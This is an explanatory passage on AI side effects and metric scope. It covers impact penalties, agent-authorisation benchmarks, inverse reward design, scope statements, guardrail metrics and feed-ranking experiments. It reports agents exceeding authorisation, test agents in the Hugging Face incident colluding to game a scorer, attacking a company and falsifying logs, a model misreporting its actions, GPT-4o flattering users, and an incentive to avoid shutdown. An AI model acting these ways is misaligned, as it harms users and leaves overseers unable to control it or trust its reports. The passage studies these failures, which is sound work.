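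Stepwise inaction also has problems, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway. If inaction leads to a crash, almost anything the system does compares well with it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car with this baseline would incur no penalty for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A designer could use a safer default, such as following the road, but would have to work one out for each task.

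Removing every incentive for a robot to offset its effects also removes its incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. Suppose a robot opens the door to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction with look-ahead penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, but doesn't reward it for closing the door. One response, from later work by Krakovna, is to return to the inaction baseline and reward the robot for every moment that its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved. They object that many tasks have no clear end, that the continuing reward could outweigh the penalty for new side effects, and that the robot would gain a reason to avoid being switched off.

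They also describe environments where tiny actions have large, unpredictable consequences. If walking across a room eventually alters the weather, a robot that accurately predicts this will incur a penalty for every step. A large penalty will stop it from acting at all, while a small one may let it cause serious harm. A coarser description of the world helps somewhat because it ignores most differences that don't matter, but someone has to decide which differences those are.

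*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with any scoring functions the designer chooses, and adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, while the system runs. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but only those that someone can recognise as undesirable.

### Penalties and constraints

A designer can impose a hard constraint instead of a penalty. This is a rule that the system must not break, however much reward it would gain. Krakovna and colleagues explain the difference with a vase and an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against irreversible changes would stop the robot from breaking the vase, but would also stop it from making the omelette. With a penalty, the robot can still make the omelette if the reward for making it is large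 enough.

The same flexibility means that a large enough reward can justify breaking the vase. In the grid example with β = 10 and stepwise inaction, breaking it lowers the robot's score by about 4.5 points, so the robot would go straight through if the detour took five extra moves instead of two. A rule against touching the vase would apply however long the detour was.

A constraint is usually better for an attribute that the designer can name and would not trade away, such as the contents of a customer's files. A penalty is more useful for attributes she has failed to name. Freezing every unmeasured attribute would be safest in theory, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but it would stop most systems from doing anything.

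She can instead list what the system may change, which forbids everything else by default. Most recent tests of language-model agents use this approach.

### Side effects of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or editing files. Developers usually score these agents on whether they finish a task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that write code, uses the term "harmful success" for a finished task that also caused unintended harm, such as deleting unrelated files. It points out that users may miss the harm because the task appears to have gone well.

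*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures something similar in 201 office tasks, which involve email, calendars and support tickets and contain four kinds of trap. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's actions, checks whether they achieved the goal and flags every change that is not on the list. Eleven models attempted each task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised change.

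| Request | Unauthorised action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Alice's email, when two emails match | Forwarding one without asking which | 38.8% |
| Reply to a customer about an outage | Also commenting on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Reply to the latest request | Replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
| Move a meeting | Sending uninvited notices to outside partners | 6.5% |

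Overall, 12.8% of runs that met the goal also included an unauthorised change. This overstates the problem for ordinary tasks because it includes ambiguous requests, where the correct response is to ask a question. Those tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts the goal as met. Among the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A buyer who compared only success rates would have missed this difference.

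Newer models still have this problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 95% of its tasks but exceeded its authorisation in 13.5% to 18.9% of runs, depending on the software that connected it to its tools. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy as when it would not. Researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents to overstep, so these rates don't show how often agents do so in everyday use.

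*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 test cases that each offer a permitted way to do the job and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the user's permission. For 86.18% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so agents could usually have avoided it. (The paper's "drift" is unrelated to the drift from a metric to a claim about welfare.)

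All these tests depend on where the researchers draw the boundary. An unauthorised comment on a ticket may do no harm or even help a colleague. *Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges this by describing its result as a measure of compliance, not harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned.

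Some of the tasks were impossible because they had been set up incorrectly. Many agents with such tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. METR concludes that the attack grew out of this joint effort and seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

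The break-in was a side effect in the sense used here, because the agents were pursuing a score that did not include Hugging Face's security. More careful wording of the task might not have prevented it, since agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. A side-effect penalty based on those records would have been vulnerable to the same tampering.

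The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, which they describe as often unreliable. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore provisional.

### When nobody has named the attribute

Any system that acts in the real world works from an incomplete description of it, which Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) consider inevitable in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A general penalty can therefore protect an attribute that nobody has named only if the system's description reflects that attribute somehow and harming it changes what the system could do later.

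SafeLife's green patterns met both conditions. The agent could observe the cells, and destroying them limited what it could do later, so AUP gave them some protection even though no one had specified that they mattered. If a video recommender leads a viewer to lose an hour's sleep, that loss probably meets neither condition. The recommender has data on what she watched but not on how she slept, and her tiredness does not limit which videos it can show her the next day.

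A list of permitted actions can protect things that nobody thought of when writing it. An agent that may edit only one document can't delete the family photos, for example. But the list doesn't prevent harm from a permitted action, such as a misleading reply to a customer. It may also leave whole types of action unrestricted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts only changes, so an agent that read private messages without altering them would pass.

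Setting the size of a penalty is also harder when the developer hasn't identified the attribute to protect. In their grid experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight β and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which already counted the side effect they wanted to prevent. A developer who doesn't know what she is protecting has no such score. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest gradually lowering their penalty weight, λ, until the system does something useful. This requires no list of attributes, but it doesn't measure how much harm remains.

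## Stating the scope to the system and to its readers

A side-effect penalty applies wherever a system operates. A developer can also tell the system where she tested its objective, so that it can be more careful elsewhere. The system needs this scope statement in a form it can compute with or follow as an instruction, while human readers need to know which conclusions the metric supports.

### Reading the reward as evidence

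A robot normally treats its reward function as the definition of success in every environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that it instead treat the function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the environment she had in mind. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the reward she intended from the one she wrote.

In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. If the robot later finds lava on the shortest route and takes its reward literally, it will drive straight in. But the robot can't infer from her reward function whether she minds lava, because the training map had none, and a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there.

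Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. When someone says that some of the apples are red, we infer that not all are, because otherwise she would have said "all". The robot likewise considers what else Alice could have written, and whether that would have made any difference.

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by her true standards. In words:

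probability that a reward is the true one ∝ its prior probability × exp(β × how good the training behaviour is under that reward) ÷ a correction for the alternatives

In symbols:

*P*(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ(*v*)) ÷ *Z*(*w*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". *w* is a possible true reward, written as a list of weights, one for each feature of the robot's route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. *v* is the proxy Alice wrote, *M* is the training environment, and φ(*v*) lists the average feature totals when the robot follows *v* in *M*. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives *w*·φ(*v*), the true value of the behaviour if *w* is correct. A higher β means more trust in Alice's skill at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β *w*·φ) over every proxy she could have written, so that a reward that gives all behaviour a high value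 gains no advantage.

**Example – a square of unfamiliar ground**

The robot loses 1 point for each move. On the training map, it can reach the target in two moves by crossing a square of grass, or in four moves on dirt. Alice could have written a proxy that ignores grass, but she wrote one that penalises it, so the robot takes the dirt route.

Suppose β is 1 and the robot starts with a 50% probability that crossing the grass truly takes away 6 points and a 50% probability that it takes away none. If it takes away 6, the dirt route is worth −4 and the grass route −8, so Alice would write the penalty with a probability of about 98%. If it takes away none, the grass route is worth −2, and she would write the penalty with a probability of about 12%. After seeing the penalty, the robot should assign a probability of about 89% to her minding grass.

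On a new map, a square of red ground lies in the way. The robot can cross it in two moves or go around it in four. It still assigns equal probability to the red ground being worth −10 or +10 points, because training would have been the same either way.

| How the robot plans | Value of crossing | Value of going around | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the proxy literally | −2 | −4 | across |
| Averages the possible rewards | −2 | −4 | across |
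| Assumes the worst possible reward | −12 | −4 | around |

The robot needs both the inference and a cautious planning method. If it simply maximises its expected reward, the two possibilities cancel out and it crosses the red ground just as it would without any uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route that does best under the worst case in a sample of plausible reward functions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible true reward functions.

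Worst-case planning also requires a point of comparison, since rewards have no natural zero. If the designer uses the starting state for this, the robot tends to stay where it is when very unsure. Comparing each route with the average behaviour on the training map worked best in the researchers' trials, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava square.

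In the two simpler versions, the robot's sensor readings could distinguish lava from other ground. One version tested for side effects, as in Alice's example. The other tested for reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the test map, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A robot that took its reward literally could mistake lava for the target. With inverse reward design, the robot allowed for the possibility that Alice might have meant either sensor, and went to the target that both sensors identified.

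In the two harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of terrain readings, with a different spread of values for each kind of ground. The designer wanted to score the target 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. She could use 1,000 examples of known ground to fit a formula from the raw numbers to these scores, or first build a classifier that sorted each square into one of the three known types.

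Inverse reward design reduced entries into lava in all of these settings, and did particularly well with the raw numbers. Every method did worse with the classifier, which has to label lava as dirt, grass or target. A single lava square labelled as the target can lead the robot into the lava.

### What the method costs

Calculating *Z*(*w*) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written, to work out how the robot would behave under each. The researchers approximated it either by considering only a sample of proxies or by treating Alice's proxy as if she had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times. Even so, planning remains a bottleneck in more complicated environments.

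The robot also avoids good surprises. If the red ground in the example were worth +10, going across would earn 8 points, but the cautious robot would still go around and lose 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

The method also fails if the robot can't represent what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, requires only that the robot have a prior probability for each possible true reward and can update it approximately. But the true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the possibilities. If the robot could score each square only by a weighted sum of its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would describe what Alice wants.

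A recommender would face the same difficulty if its developer had checked minutes watched against viewers' judgements for music but not for news. Inverse reward design could make the system cautious about news if its data distinguish news from music. It would do little about a mistake within the music tests, because the method assumes that the proxy led to good behaviour there. The method also treats designers' errors as independent, although real developers may share a bias. No human designers took part in the experiments.

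### Limits written as instructions

Language-model agents can take their limits in words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the assistant both understand. This covers:

- which sub-goals the assistant may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or using data
- when the assistant must stop and ask.

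OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date this section to September 2025 and compare the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. In one example from the Model Spec, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant checks the details with her: three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and all reservations complete within 24 hours.

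The assistant must keep to the agreed scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Any agents it delegates work to have the same limits. Every scope expires at a set time, and the assistant then stops until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI suggests recording the permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time in a set format so that the platform can check and enforce them. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users approve every request out of habit.

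These rules mostly limit actions. An assistant could obey all of them and still raise a metric past the point where it is meaningful. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* comes closer to limiting a metric. It describes an intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site", though someone still has to decide which time is beneficial. A template from the US Department of Energy (2026) for instructing coding assistants combines both kinds of limit, with headings for allowed and prohibited actions and another for the checks, physical constraints, baselines or expert reviews that define success.

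A user can do the same in a few sentences.

**Example – an instruction that limits a metric**

"Make our help pages easier to read. Use the reading-ease score as a guide up to 70, because we haven't checked whether higher scores help our customers. Don't remove steps or safety warnings to raise the score. If a page can't reach 50 without losing information, leave it unchanged and tell me."

Reading-ease scores depend on word and sentence length, so an assistant could raise a score by cutting a long but necessary term. The instruction states the range in which the user trusts the score, two things the score omits, and an acceptable way for the assistant to fall short.

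### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

A written limit only helps if the system follows it. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully reflect the document. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly for this reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

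According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in internal tests the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, and used external tools when that was unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. This makes the scope problem harder to manage, because a user who relies on the model's own report may not learn that it exceeded its scope.

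Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says that the model did get better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. One plausible reason is that a persistent agent reaches the limits of what it is allowed to do more often than one that gives up early. OpenAI has not settled on a cause and plans to investigate.

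All three articles rely on a Wall Street Journal report, and none gives a failure rate, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. But OpenAI had published its rule on scope a year earlier, and its newer model was still worse at staying within the limits users set. A developer who writes limits into a system's instructions should therefore test whether the system keeps to them.

### Model cards and Reward Reports

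People who read a system's results also need to know its limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each model, in response to errors that came to light only after companies had put models to use. For example, Joy Buolamwini found as a graduate student that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face.

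*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a longer document for systems that keep changing after release. It concentrates on what the system optimises. The table matches the fields of the two formats as closely as possible.

| Subject | Model card | Reward Report |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Organisation deploying it, dates the reward is in use, contact |
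| Purpose | Primary intended uses and users | Goal, and why a learning system suits it better than fixed rules |
| Exclusions | Out-of-scope uses | No separate field; interests left out of scope appear under "stakeholders" |
| Objective | No separate field; may appear under training details | Metrics in the reward, why the designers chose them and how they combined them |
| Other measures | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Oversight metrics, and why they are not in the reward |
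| Evidence | Test data, with results for separate groups and combinations of groups | Test environment and results, and how far they apply to the deployed system |
| Known problems | Ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations | Known failure modes, including reward hacking, and limitations |
| People affected | Groups relevant to performance | Stakeholders, and how they can contest a decision |
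| Changes | Version number | Review schedule, events that trigger a review, changelog |

Mitchell and colleagues ask that model cards report results for combinations of groups, because separate results for each group can hide a problem. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women were White secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs. Separate averages for women and for Black viewers could similarly hide a recommender's failures for Black women.

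The field for out-of-scope uses also has no close equivalent in a Reward Report. Mitchell and colleagues modelled it on the warning labels on food and toys, and one of their sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". (A token is a word or part of a word.) European law gives legal force to a related idea, a system's intended purpose.

Reward Reports are better suited to recording an objective and how it changes. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why a series of model cards would not be enough:

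- A system's effects change as people respond to it and developers update it.
- A card does not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it or what evidence would change their minds.
- Users may see the same interface while the model behind it changes.

Some of the effects a Reward Report should record occur outside the system. In Los Gatos, California, routing apps sent drivers down a shortcut that could not handle the traffic, and suburban roads became congested. Measurements taken before the apps redirected traffic would no longer have described those roads.

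The researchers also wrote a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. Its model and model cards were already public, but writing the report raised further questions, such as whether Meta judged performance by the length of conversations, which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation.

Revising a document regularly could be a problem if developers can widen its scope after seeing good results. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper, presents the reports as documentation to write in advance. The later version adds regular revision, with a changelog of what changed and why, so a reader can check whether the developer excluded teenagers before or after their results came in.

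Neither format has a field for how far developers can raise a metric before it stops tracking the target, or for conclusions about welfare that readers should not draw. A scope statement has to add both. For example, a model card can warn people not to use a recommender for children without warning them not to infer that it makes adults happier.

### A complete scope statement

The following statement is for an invented video app. Its developers already rank videos by subscription and date, and now want to add predicted minutes watched. In an eight-week experiment, they randomly assigned viewers to four versions of the ranking. A higher weight on predicted minutes means more optimisation pressure.

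| Weight on minutes | Minutes per person per day | Viewers who judged their time well spent | Share of viewing between midnight and 5 am |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 40 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 | 44 | 64% | 8% |
| 2 | 48 | 65% | 10% |
| 3 | 54 | 60% | 13% |

About 5,000 viewers of each version answered the survey, so differences of less than about 2 percentage points could be due to chance.

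**Example – scope statement for a video recommender**

- Metric and objective: average minutes watched per person per day, counting each video once even if it loops. The system ranks videos partly by how much it expects them to add to this number.
- Target: time that viewers consider well spent when the company asks them the next day.
- People: adults in Britain and Ireland who have used the app for at least three months. Only 12% of those asked answered the survey, and the others may feel differently.
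- Setting: the home page of the phone app, with music, comedy and cooking videos. The experiment did not include news, health or children's videos.
- Tested range: weights from 0 to 3, over eight weeks. The survey result improved up to a weight of 1, showed no clear change at 2 and fell at 3.
- Limit in use: a weight of 1.
- Omitted attributes that the system may affect: viewers' sleep, what they believe, their time with other people, the income of video makers, and the lives of people who do not use the app.
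- Guardrail measures: viewing between midnight and 5 am must stay at or below 9% of the total. Channels outside the 100 most popular must keep at least 30% of views. Account closures must not exceed the rate under the reference policy.
- Stopping condition: the company keeps a random 5% of viewers on the reference policy. It returns everyone to that policy if, for two weeks in a row, a guardrail measure passes its limit or the survey result is more than 2 points below that of the 5%. The head of research can order this without the product team's agreement.
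- Permitted inference: over eight weeks, a weight of 1 increased viewing by the tested group and the share who judged their time well spent.
- Forbidden inferences: that viewers are happier, healthier or better informed; that more minutes would be a further improvement; that the result applies to other people or videos; that any other way of raising minutes would have the same effect.
- Review: after six months, or sooner if the company adds a new kind of video or changes how the app counts minutes. The changelog records every revision and the results available at the time.

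The company chose a weight of 1 because of the guardrail on night viewing. A weight of 2 pushed night viewing above 9% and did no better on the survey, within the margin of error. Night viewing is only a rough proxy for lost sleep. It would include a night-shift nurse watching on her break and miss someone who watched until eleven and then lay awake.

Some omitted attributes have no guardrail measure, and the company should at least not make claims about these. It doesn't know what its viewers come to believe or how much time they spend with their families, and the next-day survey would not show that a health video a viewer enjoyed was false. So it has kept health and news out of the tested setting and forbidden any inference that viewers are better informed.

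### Three claims to check

A reader can use the statement to judge what the company later reports.

1. "In our eight-week test, 64% of established adult users in Britain and Ireland who answered our survey judged their time well spent with the new ranking, compared with 61% under the old one." This is inside the scope. It names the people, the period and the comparison, and it reports the survey result as a survey result. If the company wanted to extend the claim to everyone who uses the app, it would need evidence about the people who didn't answer.

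2. "Viewing is up 10%, which shows that we are improving people's lives." This is outside the scope, although the 10% is correct. Viewers' lives include their sleep and relationships, which the metric omits. Replacing "improving people's lives" with "giving people more of what they value" would not solve the problem, because the claim would still treat minutes as a measure of value.

3. "Our new reminder notifications have raised viewing to 43 minutes a day. That is below the 44 minutes we tested, so viewers should find their time better spent." This is also outside the scope. The figure falls within the range of the experiment, but the experiment raised minutes by changing which videos people saw. As with the study app, the company would need a separate experiment on reminders.

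## Checking deployed systems against what they were not trained on

During an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people had to search again, and that they clicked on more advertisements because these were now more relevant than the search results. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so a team that looked only at those numbers would have had reason to keep the bug.

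To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The company decides how many users see each version in an experiment, so the number of users doesn't show which version is better. People may enter more queries per session because they are struggling, or fewer because they have given up. Sessions per user is the most informative of the three measures, because satisfied people come back.

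Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month, with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug cuts sessions per user to 9.5 but raises queries per session to 2.4. Total queries rise by 14%, to 22,800, even though people are starting to leave. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend raising sessions per user, and raising revenue only if sessions per user don't fall.

Sessions per user is also a proxy. It suits a search engine because a dissatisfied person can easily switch to another one, but people may return to a video app out of habit.

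### Choosing guardrail measures

A guardrail measure is one that a developer watches and won't allow to worsen, but doesn't try to raise. Bing's staff needed such measures when they tested a new layout for ad titles. Within hours, an alert warned them that revenue was too high, which usually means a serious bug, such as recording revenue twice. Kohavi reports in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same title as the paper, that this increase was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. The staff could not have distinguished this success from the earlier bug by looking at revenue alone.

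Bing combines revenue and user experience in one score, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the book's opening chapter. Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing several measures to one. Choosing between a combined score and a separate guardrail resembles choosing between a side-effect penalty and a constraint. In a combined score, a large enough gain in revenue can offset a worse user experience. A separate guardrail on user experience prevents this, but someone has to decide where to set it.

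A scope statement's list of omitted attributes can suggest good guardrails, starting with the attributes the system can affect. The data for these guardrails should come from a source that the system and its managers don't control. Thomas and Uminsky describe how England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments in the 2000s. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients in under four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been seen that quickly. Some hospitals had made patients wait in queues of ambulances. A video app that measured lost sleep only through its own viewing logs would have a similar weakness, because it controls the logs.

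Developers also can't design metrics for problems that nobody has imagined. Thomas and Uminsky cite the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues for combining metrics with research that lets users describe their experience in their own words. If several users say that an app has caused arguments at home, its developer can add a question about this to the next survey.

Guardrails become less reliable as developers test more versions against them. Suppose a new version actually worsens a guardrail measure by exactly the threshold for failing the experiment. Chance will push the measured result above or below that threshold about equally often, so about half of such versions will pass. A developer who tests 20 of them and releases the ones that pass will release about ten harmful versions.

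### What engagement ranking selects

Social media companies mostly rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a person is to reply, share, click or linger. Engagement data can't show whether people are glad to have seen a post, so outside researchers have asked them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

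The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the writer expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

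The tweets the algorithm chose also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. They also felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since platforms test whether an algorithm brings people back.

Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. A developer who checked this against users' overall preferences would have found slight agreement (+0.06) and might not have checked further. But for political tweets, users preferred the newest-first list. The metric's stated scope therefore needed to cover politics separately, much as YouTube came to treat news separately from music.

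One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about twenty. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, this problem largely disappeared. A real platform might do better still, because it has far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

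The study covers only one moment, so it can't show whether these feelings lasted. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Finding lasting effects requires changing what people see and tracking them for months. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers restored newest-first feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation.

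In a longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which favoured constructive posts, added news from reliable sources or made similar changes. They named ten outcomes in advance and planned to combine the results for all five alternatives.

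| Outcome | Change compared with the usual ranking |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | down 0.027 standard deviations |
| Users' experience of the platforms | worse by 0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | down 0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | down 0.2 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | up 0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being | no effect found |
| News knowledge | no effect found |

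The first result includes a 1.5-point drop, on a 100-point scale, in the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other party. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop would undo about two and a half years of growth.

The evidence for this drop is only moderately strong. If the ten outcomes were independent and none had really changed, at least one would still pass the usual significance test 40% of the time. But the drop is close to those in two earlier experiments (2.1 and 0.96 points), which makes a fluke less likely. The researchers could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so they may have underestimated the effect of a full release.

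The results also illustrate how a guardrail can help a developer choose between versions. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, and favouring constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced it by 0.042. A developer who measured only hostility would have had no reason to prefer either version. But adding news also made users' experience worse by 0.068, while the other version had no clear effect on it.

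A platform that adopted one of these rankings could reasonably claim that it had made its users slightly less hostile to the other party, but not that it had improved their lives, because Stray and colleagues looked for an effect on well-being and did not find one.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

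OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone who describes a reckless plan may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises it. Adding the ratings also weakened the influence of OpenAI's main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

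OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, automatic tests missed the problem, and OpenAI had told its human testers to look at tone and style but had not mentioned sycophancy. Some testers still thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked the new version in an A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions to randomly chosen groups.

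That A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether people liked an answer when they read it. If training on ratings makes a model more flattering, the model will also score better on a test based on users' approval. A useful guardrail would have measured something other than approval, such as how often the model agreed with a false statement or endorsed a plan that independent experts considered dangerous.

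People's use of ChatGPT had also changed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company as saying that people had begun to rely on it for "deeply personal advice", which was less common a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in a conversation about leaving a spouse than in one about a spreadsheet. A developer should therefore regularly check what people use a system for, and review its scope when a new kind of use appears.

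After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better aim than thumbs-up ratings, but outsiders would need data on what happens to users afterwards to tell whether the company achieves it.

### Asking people again later

A developer can collect some of that data by surveying the same people twice.

**Example – advice about leaving a job**

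A company randomly gives one of two chatbots to people who ask whether they should resign. It asks them to rate the answer right away and, two months later, to say whether the advice helped.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the answer good at once | 82% | 90% |
| Replied to the later survey | 60% | 60% |
| Of those who replied, said the advice helped | 70% | 58% |

The immediate ratings favour version B, but the later ones favour version A. However, 40% of people did not reply to the later survey. If none of them found the advice helpful, the true figure for version A is 42%, and if all did, it is 82%. The range for version B is 35% to 75%. These ranges overlap a lot, so the company needs some reason to think that the people who did not reply were similar in both groups. It could pay a random sample of them to answer.

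Long studies lose many participants. If people who are unhappy with a new version leave in larger numbers, those who remain will make it look better than it is. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to their second and 3,739 to their third, but found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

Later answers are not always more accurate. A person who resigned on bad advice may come to defend the decision, or may have forgotten what the chatbot told her. The company will learn more if it also asks about facts, such as whether she has found another job. Thomas and Uminsky mention that the Japanese company SoftBank measures performance over three different periods, partly because this makes the measures harder to game.

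### Working out what caused a change

Suppose viewers of a video app sleep worse this winter than last summer. The cause may be the recommender, but it may also be exams, long nights or a rise in unemployment. The usual way to deal with this attribution problem is to keep some people on the old version.

| Share who sleep well | Summer | Winter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ranking | 70% | 64% | −6 points |
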